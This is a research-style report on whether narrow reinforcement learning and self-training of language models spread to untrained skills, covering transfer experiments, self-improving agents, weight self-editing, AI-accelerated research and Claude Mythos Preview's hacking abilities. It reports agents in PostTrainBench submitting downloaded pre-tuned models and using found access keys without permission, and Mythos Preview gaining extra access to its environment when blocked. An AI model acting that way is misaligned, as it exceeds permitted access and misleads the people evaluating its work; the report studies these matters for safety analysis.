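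Shenfeld and colleagues argued that RL causes less forgetting because a model that learns from its own answers stays closer to where it started, and *One-Token Rollout* (2025) gives the same reason.

A self-training loop that trains a model on another system's answers is therefore more likely to erode unrelated skills than one that uses the model's own answers. Developers are also trying to prevent the forgetting that RL still causes. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) describes a method that mixes general material back into training and gives more weight to areas where the model is doing badly. In tests on two small models that handle images and text, the method preserved general ability and improved reasoning. A developer who wanted restriction to weaken dangerous skills would have to avoid such methods, or at least keep those skills out of the material mixed back in.

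### Agents that move to a new environment

Experiments with agents show that on-policy training doesn't guarantee transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by RL in one text-based environment at a time and then tested it in others. The agent does household chores in ALFWorld, buys products that match a description in WebShop, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, and carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld.

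The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the team prepared two starting versions. They briefly trained Version 1 with RL in WebShop. Version 2 learned from example runs in SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop before the main training. The table gives each version's starting success rate and the change in percentage points after training in each environment.

| Version | Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
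|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting score | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | not compared |
| 1 | ALFWorld | **+47.2** | −19.2 | +1.5 | not compared |
| 1 | WebShop | −15.0 | **+23.6** | +0.3 | not compared |
| 1 | Sokoban | −5.3 | −19.4 | **+36.0** | not compared |
| 2 | Starting score | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| 2 | ALFWorld | **+60.6** | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| 2 | WebShop | −4.9 | **+28.7** | −5.1 | −4.2 |
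| 2 | Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | **+35.7** | −5.0 |
| 2 | SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | **+20.2** |

The agents became much better at the practised task, but 16 of their 18 scores outside the training environment fell, some slightly and some considerably, and the two gains were tiny. These results are the best evidence in this group for the restriction argument. They are also steadier than Guru's, because each score averages the last four saved versions from three separate runs.

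Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made Guru, got almost the opposite result in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They gave models a sandbox (a virtual computer with a command line and a file editor). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by RL on questions about documents such as encyclopedia entries, fiction and news, stored in files that the model had to find and open.

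This practice improved the model's sandbox scores in all seven areas the team tested. Scores rose from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics, from 49.3% to 63.3% in chemistry, and from 29.0% to 38.7% in instruction following. The software repair score rose only slightly, from 11.2% to 12.8%.

However, before this training, the model had done better at mathematics and chemistry without the sandbox, scoring 46.0% and 56.4%. It had used the sandbox aimlessly, averaging 23.7 turns per task, which training cut to 7.0. Without the sandbox, the trained model improved much less, by 5.0 points in mathematics and 1.3 in chemistry. So most of the broad gain probably came from learning to use a computer, a skill that helps in many subjects.

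Another of the team's runs, which is closer to a coding loop, trained the same model only on software engineering and raised its software-repair score from 11.2% to 17.4%. Of the twelve scores in the six other areas, each tested with and without the sandbox, five rose and seven fell. Training only on mathematics helped more with chemistry, raising the score with the sandbox to 60.0%, and also raised the software-repair score to 15.2%.

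Transfer between agent tasks may also happen in much larger models. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports on his blog that Mehta and others trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on long tool-use tasks that included no coding, and that the model got better at software engineering. This is a second-hand account, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments above.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they started with different models. The Guru team used a base model that had never had RL, so it probably had plenty of room for easy improvement. Some of that improvement can come from learning to answer in the expected form. The team tried to rule this out by training until scores levelled off and repeating the work with a larger model that followed instructions better. In their controlled test, Hu and colleagues started with a small model that already imitated a stronger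 reasoning model. It had less to gain from general practice at reasoning, and it had more existing ability that training could damage.

Pretraining data may also affect how well gains carry over. The Guru researchers suggest that mathematics, coding and science improved readily because they are common in pretraining data, so the model already had abilities that training on almost any reasoning task could bring out. Logic, simulation and table questions are rarer, and usually needed training in their own domain. This explanation fits the results in the table, but the researchers didn't vary the pretraining data to test it.

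The agent experiment offers some support of a different kind. Version 2 had seen examples from ALFWorld and WebShop before RL, and it lost less ability in those environments than version 1 did. In Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover, version 2 always got worse, while version 1 improved slightly. Seeing examples before RL seems to protect the skills they cover and leave others more vulnerable.

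Similarity between domains is another plausible factor, but people aren't very good at judging it. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics and coding helped each other in the released models, which they attribute to the strict, step-by-step reasoning the two have in common. ALFWorld looks far more like SciWorld than Sokoban does, since ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms. Yet the agent's success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, and only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban.

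Liu and colleagues think that Sokoban preserves other skills because it gives the agent a lot of information to process and requires long plans. They tested the effect of extra information by adding irrelevant details to the environments, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. When version 1 trained on Sokoban with such distractions, its WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 24.8%, compared with a fall to 15.0% without them. The team acknowledges that four environments are too few to establish a general rule.

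Seemingly minor choices about the training data can also affect how much gains carry over. When the Guru team removed the easier mathematics problems, the model gained 5.9 points on a hard mathematics competition test, but its programming barely improved. Training on the full mix of mathematics problems raised the base model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 72.6% to 82.3%, while training on only the harder problems raised it to 73.1%.

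Transfer is more likely when several domains depend on the same tool. An agent that learns to search files can use the skill on a chemistry paper or a legal contract, whereas a better strategy for Sokoban has fewer uses. Tools can also supply missing knowledge. In the sandbox study, a model working on a chemistry task installed software from the internet that converts compound names into molecular structures, although nobody had trained it on that program. A coding loop that teaches a model to find and install software may therefore improve its work in fields absent from the training data, if the model has internet access when people use it.

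### New skills or latent ones?

These experiments show when scores rise, but they don't settle why. RL might teach a model new skills, or it might make the model more reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and the answer affects how much protection a narrow training scope can offer.

Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model must be reliable to score high at k = 1, but at k = 256 it needs only one correct answer in 256 attempts at a problem.

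In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The team also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this kind of RL achieves.

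A made-up example shows how the base model can do better than the RL-trained model when both get many attempts. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model will still solve only A. Training has made the model much more useful, but it no longer occasionally solves B.

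*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and others, also suggests that training draws out abilities a model already has. According to the Guru paper, Shao's team got large gains in mathematics by rewarding answers at random, and even by rewarding answers it knew to be wrong. A model can't learn which answers are right from random rewards, so it must already have had the ability. Other researchers got large gains from a single training example. But these effects were much weaker in other model families than in Qwen, so they may reflect how Qwen's makers trained it. Guru and the sandbox training also used Qwen models, so their results may not apply as well to other families.

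The Guru researchers then repeated the pass@k comparison on their own models, which were trained on all six domains. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, roughly as Yue's team would expect, but the 32-billion-parameter base model was still behind at 256. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models didn't solve in the number of attempts tested. The team thinks RL may bring out existing skills in familiar domains and teach new ones in unfamiliar domains.

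Pass@k can't fully settle the question, partly because it depends on the settings used to generate answers. The Guru team found that making a trained model's answers more varied improved its results at high k. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a question have about a 23% chance of including the right answer.

Other researchers reply that RL needs more time or a better order of problems. The Guru paper cites 2025 work by Liu and others, unrelated to the agent study above, in which prolonged RL found strategies that the base model didn't produce even with extensive sampling. The effect was strongest where the base model had struggled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a curriculum. The strong version of Yue's conclusion,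 that RL can't take a model beyond its base, now looks doubtful, but the weaker version, that much of what RL does is bring out existing skills, has held up well.

If RL mostly brings out latent skills, self-training on coding can't take a model beyond what its base model could already do. But the experiments with random rewards suggest that even a poor training signal may be enough to make a latent skill reliable. If so, keeping the training narrow would do little to contain those skills. To find the limit, a developer would have to test the base model with many attempts at each dangerous task, because a single attempt could easily miss a skill the model shows only occasionally.

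If RL also teaches new skills, even a thorough test of the base model won't show the limit of what the model can do after training. But the clearest new skill in the Guru study, solving zebra puzzles, appeared only after training that included logic problems. On this evidence, limiting the training domains is most effective at stopping skills that are absent from the base model and unlike anything in the training data, and least effective when the base model already has a skill but performs it unreliably.

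A teacher model can weaken even the first kind of protection. Yue's team found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can introduce reasoning patterns that the learner's base model didn't have. A stronger model that writes the training examples can therefore bring new abilities into the loop, although it would have to pass them on through coding examples.

### How far a developer can rely on weak transfer

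The average results support the idea that restricting training to a few domains limits gains elsewhere. Hu's team found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain grew as training continued, then levelled off. The gap was wider in larger models. In the four-environment study, nearly every agent lost ability in environments other than the one it was trained in. Without other information, it is reasonable to guess that a model trained only on coding will improve far more at coding than at medicine.

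Six of Hu's 18 models improved outside their training domains. A safety barrier must be more reliable than that, because it has to hold for the particular model that a developer releases. Some of the differences that affected whether gains carried over, such as the choice of starting model or the removal of easy problems, are left out of a description like "trained only on mathematics". A self-training loop may change such details many times without a person checking each change.

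These studies also don't test many of the skills that worry people most. They include medical exams, shopping tasks and zebra puzzles, but no tests of breaking into computers or planning a biological attack. The experiments found transfer most often between tasks that shared tools or ways of reasoning, as hacking and ordinary programming do. Biological weapons depend more on specialist knowledge, so the poor transfer from coding to law and medicine is more relevant to them.

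## What have self-trained systems learned beyond the tasks they were scored on?

Self-trained systems often improve at tasks they were never scored on. In two experiments, models that practised only coding puzzles got better at mathematics, and models that played only simple games got better at science questions. Most of these gains look like better use of abilities the base models already had. Both experiments tested few skills far from the training tasks, so they don't show how far the gains can spread.

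### Practice at puzzles and games

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model sets itself puzzles made of a short Python program, an input, and the resulting output. To solve a puzzle, the model has to supply the missing part by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples.

The model earns rewards for setting good puzzles as well as for solving them. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − s, unless it never solves the puzzle, in which case the reward is 0. A puzzle it solves one time in four earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards puzzles that are hard but solvable, so the puzzles can get harder as it improves. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

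Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on three benchmarks of ordinary programming and six of mathematics, none of which the loop had used. A general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 3.2 points in programming and 10.9 in mathematics, although its score on one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, fell by 1.9 points. By comparison, models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated collections of coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

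The next table shows average scores before and after the same self-training for four other starting models.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |

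Among the Qwen coding models, the gain in mathematics tripled from the smallest model to the largest, while the gain in programming stayed between 3.6 and 5.0 points. A developer who looked only at the programming benchmarks would have missed the 22.8-point gain in mathematics. A small gain on the measured tasks doesn't guarantee a small gain elsewhere.

Some of the individual mathematics scores are not very reliable. The AIME competition has 30 questions a year and each model answered each question once, so the general model's rise from 6.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 questions means two more correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's gain on MATH-500, from 54.0% to 72.6%, is more reliable because that test has 500 problems.

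*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used practice tasks that were even further from the tests. A model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, which uses a three-card deck, and was rewarded only for the result of each game. Because the model played against itself, its opponent improved as it did, and it kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier version.

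Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and a test covering a wide range of academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). The average score across all eight rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and from 39.5% to 49.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model on Kuhn Poker alone, a three-card game, produced nearly the whole gain, raising its average to 43.4%.

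To find out why, the team had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the kinds of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This fits the idea that the games strengthened some general habits of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model carried those habits from games to mathematics.

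The experiments with other opponents are better evidence. When the model trained against an opponent that moved at random, its performance collapsed. Against a fixed opponent, it improved for a while and then levelled off, apparently because it had found weaknesses it could exploit. The gain depended on having a suitable opponent, so it probably didn't come from just any extra training, as the gains from random rewards in the previous section seem to have.

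### Better use of existing abilities

The 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.2% to 58.5%. Playing tic-tac-toe wouldn't have taught it subjects the test covers, such as chemistry, so it presumably got better at reasoning with facts it already had. The true gain may differ somewhat, because the base model was tested using prompts with worked examples and the trained model may not have been.

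Models that had already received further training gained much less from the games. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.0 points for a Llama model already tuned to follow instructions and 1.4 points for a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Their earlier training had probably brought out much of what the games would have.

Absolute Zero's results fit the same explanation. After self-training, the general 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% in mathematics, compared with 37.0% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model. Reaching 38.4% without human-written problems is impressive, but it is only slightly better than what Qwen achieved with more ordinary training.

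A similar comparison makes one of the SPIRAL results less alarming. The team also tested its models against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on games missing from training, including one called Truth and Deception. The base model won 49.6% of these games, a copy trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%, and one trained on all three training games won 84.0%. But the ordinary instruction-tuned version won 75.5% without any self-play, so most of the rise probably reflects general competence at following the rules and holding a conversation. The remaining few points could still reflect a real gain in the ability to deceive.

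Since the Darwin Gödel Machine never changes its language model's weights, its gains can only come from better use of existing abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested how well those gains carried over to new tasks. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The original agent scored 14.2%, and an agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself scored 30.7%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%, which could be partly luck. A version that evolved on Python exercises alone did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

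The gains also carried over to other language models. On SWE-bench, the original agent scored 23.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the evolved agent scored 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0%, about the same as with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Someone who tested both Claude models with only the original agent would have seen no improvement in the newer one and missed about 40 points of its ability.

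This matters for safety testing because a test of a self-improved agent covers one combination of model and tools, and a later user can put a stronger model inside the same tools. However, all of these transfer tests were about programming. They show that better coding tools help with other coding, which is much less surprising than a gain in a distant field.

### A model that edits its own weights

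In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported a more direct kind of self-modification in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems, and a Python workspace with the usual training methods switched off. The model could write new values into the weights and run itself up to 20 times to see the effect before submitting or withdrawing the edit.

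In one session, the model noticed that many of its answers never ended. It had reached the token limit (the maximum length of an answer) on 80.5% of the problems, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, u, that separated the two. It then weakened that direction slightly in two of its weight matrices:

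new W = W − 0.05 u uᵀW

This removes 5% of the matrix W's output along u and leaves the rest unchanged. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In a later set of eight sessions, the researchers' software also tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8%. It made the same change to a timing setting across many layers, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

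The model seems to have learned to stop more often, rather than to do harder mathematics. In one example, the base model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never gave its answer. An earlier experiment at MIT suggests the same. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit also stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

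In Fan and colleagues' second experiment, a small change affected many skills. They replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of the model, and the copy then solved almost nothing. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix and capped the extreme values, using only written mathematics problems to check its work. The repair raised the copy's average score on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score. On a test of clicking the right item on a screen, the copy's score rose from 0% to 89%.

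The model's image skills improved, although nobody had asked for this and the model hadn't tested them. But the noise had only blocked these skills, so the experiment shows recovery rather than new learning. Edits can also do broad damage. A 9-billion-parameter model in the same family submitted an edit to its own weights that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These results all come from one model family, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

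### When an agent trains another model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) seems well suited to measuring side effects, because each agent tunes a model for one benchmark at a time. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes the test as pairing seven benchmarks with four small base models, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover competition and school mathematics, programming, calling software functions, science questions, open-ended requests and health advice.

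The best agent in the original paper averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers had tuned for general use. Agents did better when the target was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the function-calling test, higher than the official version's score.

These headline scores cover only the benchmark each model was tuned for, so they can't show whether the function-calling model got worse at health advice or better at programming. Running the other six benchmarks on every tuned model would add 168 scores per agent and probably reveal a good deal about side effects.

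Some agents in these runs also broke the rules in ways that can bring broad abilities into a training loop that selects only for performance on a narrow task. Some downloaded a model that its developer had already tuned and submitted that instead of training their own. Such a model keeps the abilities it gained from all of its developer's training, even if the agent's only target was school mathematics. Other agents found access keys to commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data, which could pass on some of a stronger model's abilities.

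Researchers have since built several systems to raise scores on this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes some that give the agent a more structured routine for finding data, training and checking results. RSI-Dojo itself produces practice tasks from which a model can learn post-training. In a loop like that, skill at building AI models is the measured domain rather than a possible side effect.

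### How much current loops improve anything

A loop that barely improves a model on its target usually has less chance of improving it elsewhere, although Absolute Zero shows that the two gains can differ. Yi and Gosai (2026) measured how well agents do research that could improve AI models in *Introducing RSI Bench*. The benchmark, which their employer Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, has 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development.

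Every task starts with a working solution, and the agent has up to 12 hours of time on a powerful graphics processor to improve it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves on a hidden test:

score = (new result − starting result) ÷ (best possible result − starting result)

If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points, so its score is about 71%. An agent whose solution does worse than the starting one gets a negative score.

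GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the 13 models tested, at 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pretraining, the source of much of a model's broad knowledge. Agents made more progress on post-training and infrastructure, which are more likely to improve existing abilities or make a model faster.

The scores may understate agents' abilities. The best possible result is a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy, that people may not be able to reach either. Scale also chose tasks that were still hard for leading models. The results are changing fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

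Agents can contribute much more when they work with people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its November 2026 report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well specified tasks", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

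METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or roughly two-fifths of the current rate. Most of this help came from AI working as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So METR's estimate doesn't contradict the low scores on RSI Bench, where agents work alone.

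Outsiders can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research could speed up progress further.

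In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity suspects that people usually specify the "well-specified" tasks. The employee also points out that training compute isn't the only kind that matters. Companies have greatly increased the computing power they use to run AI models that write code, design experiments and generate data. On this view, METR found a technology helping to produce better versions of itself, as iron tools once helped people make more iron, rather than a system developing its own successor.

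Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that better scores on automatically checked tasks don't show that models are improving in the other ways self-improvement would need. This is a fair criticism of predictions about runaway progress. But it doesn't support a safety argument based on narrow measurement, because an index that covers only what is easy to check can miss growth in other skills as easily as their absence.

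Even the measured skills may be more advanced than the public can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models. Outside researchers can't test those models themselves, so they depend on the company, or on evaluators it gives access to, to look for unplanned skills.

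### Skills the experiments didn't test

Tests of these systems beyond their training tasks have mostly used a few benchmarks chosen in advance, often close to those tasks. Absolute Zero trained on coding puzzles and was tested on programming and mathematics, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself on one set of programming tasks and was tested on another. SPIRAL's tests were further from the games it trained on, but they still measured reasoning on questions with definite answers. We can't determine from gains on such tests which other skills improved, or where the improvement stopped.

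The choice of tests may also make transfer look more reliable than it is. A team that wants to show better reasoning will choose reasoning tests and may miss a loss in another area. Hu and colleagues found the large loss in one version of Absolute Zero by testing a wider range of subjects.

The main results for Absolute Zero, SPIRAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the weight-editing model include no test of whether the system got better at breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. SPIRAL's deception game comes closest to testing a hazardous skill, but the team used it to measure strategic reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but this doesn't show what their agents could have done if asked.

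Zhao and colleagues noticed, without looking for it, that the Llama version of their model occasionally produced disturbing lines of reasoning. They called this an "uh-oh moment". It concerns the model's behaviour more than its abilities, but it illustrates that people reading a model's output can find things that benchmark scores don't show.

Fan and colleagues recommend checking every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, and having a person approve it before use. In their own experiments, they measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers. Determining whether self-training had added hazardous skills would require running the same tests for those skills before and after training.

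## Have frontier models gained dangerous skills they were not trained for?

Hacking is the best-documented candidate for a dangerous skill that frontier models gained without being trained for it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. The company said the model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix security flaws before similar models became widely available.

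Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this. If that is right, the model gained a dangerous skill that was never directly rewarded. But Anthropic may have rewarded the skill by giving the model hacking tasks during reinforcement learning. The public evidence fits both explanations, which have different consequences for a developer who hopes to keep a model narrow.

### Anthropic's explanation

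Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They say the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible because the two tasks share many steps. Their explanation, if correct, contradicts the second premise of the restriction argument, that training strengthens a skill only if using it raises the measured scores.

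Anthropic's statement leaves room for a fair amount of security training. A model might, for instance, practise finding and patching flaws and learn to exploit them as a by-product. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further than the statement and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all.

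While building an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a small research team improve the model's ability to find flaws in code, patch them, and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided improvements that would clearly favour attackers. If Mythos Preview had similar training, it was trained to find flaws, though it might still have learned to exploit them without being trained to.

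### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to write an exploit on its own.

The best outside measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a test system and retrieving hidden text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

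AISI also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

The table compares the two Claude models on this simulation and four other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the figures for CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

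| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced in CyberGym | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | AISI |
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Working exploits in ExploitGym | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Flaws in ExploitBench that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 | Cheng and colleagues |

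The gains were moderate on the first two tests and very large on the three that required exploits. Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits. Anthropic ran every test in the table except AISI's, although ExploitBench's creators checked Anthropic's results on that benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked into whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

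Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search for them had also risen sharply. Anthropic alone had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. When the model examined curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

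So the sharp improvement in writing exploits most needs explaining. Anthropic said it had avoided strengthening this kind of skill in Sonnet 4.5. If the company kept to that policy, the improvement is good evidence that an untrained skill can grow quickly, but if it dropped the policy, that change may be enough to explain the improvement.

### The case for direct training

Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models can practise on plenty of open-source software, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying one out. Carlini and colleagues note that an automatic tool can reliably separate real memory flaws from imaginary ones. Anthropic also had the sandboxes it used for coding agents, and years of safety tests that it could have turned into training tasks.

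Mythos Preview's uneven scores offer some support for this explanation. A large jump in one skill often comes from training aimed at it, while more pretraining tends to bring smaller gains across many subjects. Mythos Preview became far better at writing exploits. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, DeepLearning.AI's article reports that it scored 94.5%, barely above the 94.3% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

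However, a score that is already above 94% can't rise much. The same article shows that other skills besides hacking also jumped. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can search through very long inputs, Mythos Preview scored 80% and Opus 4.6 scored 38.7%. Anthropic may have trained for that directly too, but the gain could also reflect broad improvement.

A general improvement could also have a much larger effect on long tasks, as in the earlier ten-step example. In ExploitGym, the success rate rose from 1.7% to 17.5%. If an exploit took ten steps, raising the reliability of each from 66% to 84% would produce roughly that rise. Real exploits are messier, but the calculation shows that a model can go from almost never succeeding at a task to succeeding fairly often without any training aimed at it.

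AISI's measurements over time also support Anthropic's position, though weakly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks.

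Models' hacking and coding skills improved at similar rates, as would be expected if hacking skill comes from general coding skill. But companies training models on both could also explain this. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the hacking trend by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Ordinary tasks may also have rewarded security skills by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training found some worrying behaviour, such as the model gaining extra access to its working environment when something blocked it. If this helped the model finish its tasks, training would have strengthened a hacking skill even if none of the tasks was about security.

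There is good reason to give Anthropic's statement more weight, because its researchers know what the training contained, while outsiders who suspect direct training are inferring it from the results. But what the statement rules out depends on what the company means by "explicitly", and a list of the training tasks would make it far more convincing.

### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic has disclosed little that would help answer this question. The system card says the model was trained on a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It then went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it a well-behaved assistant, but the card doesn't name the reinforcement learning tasks.

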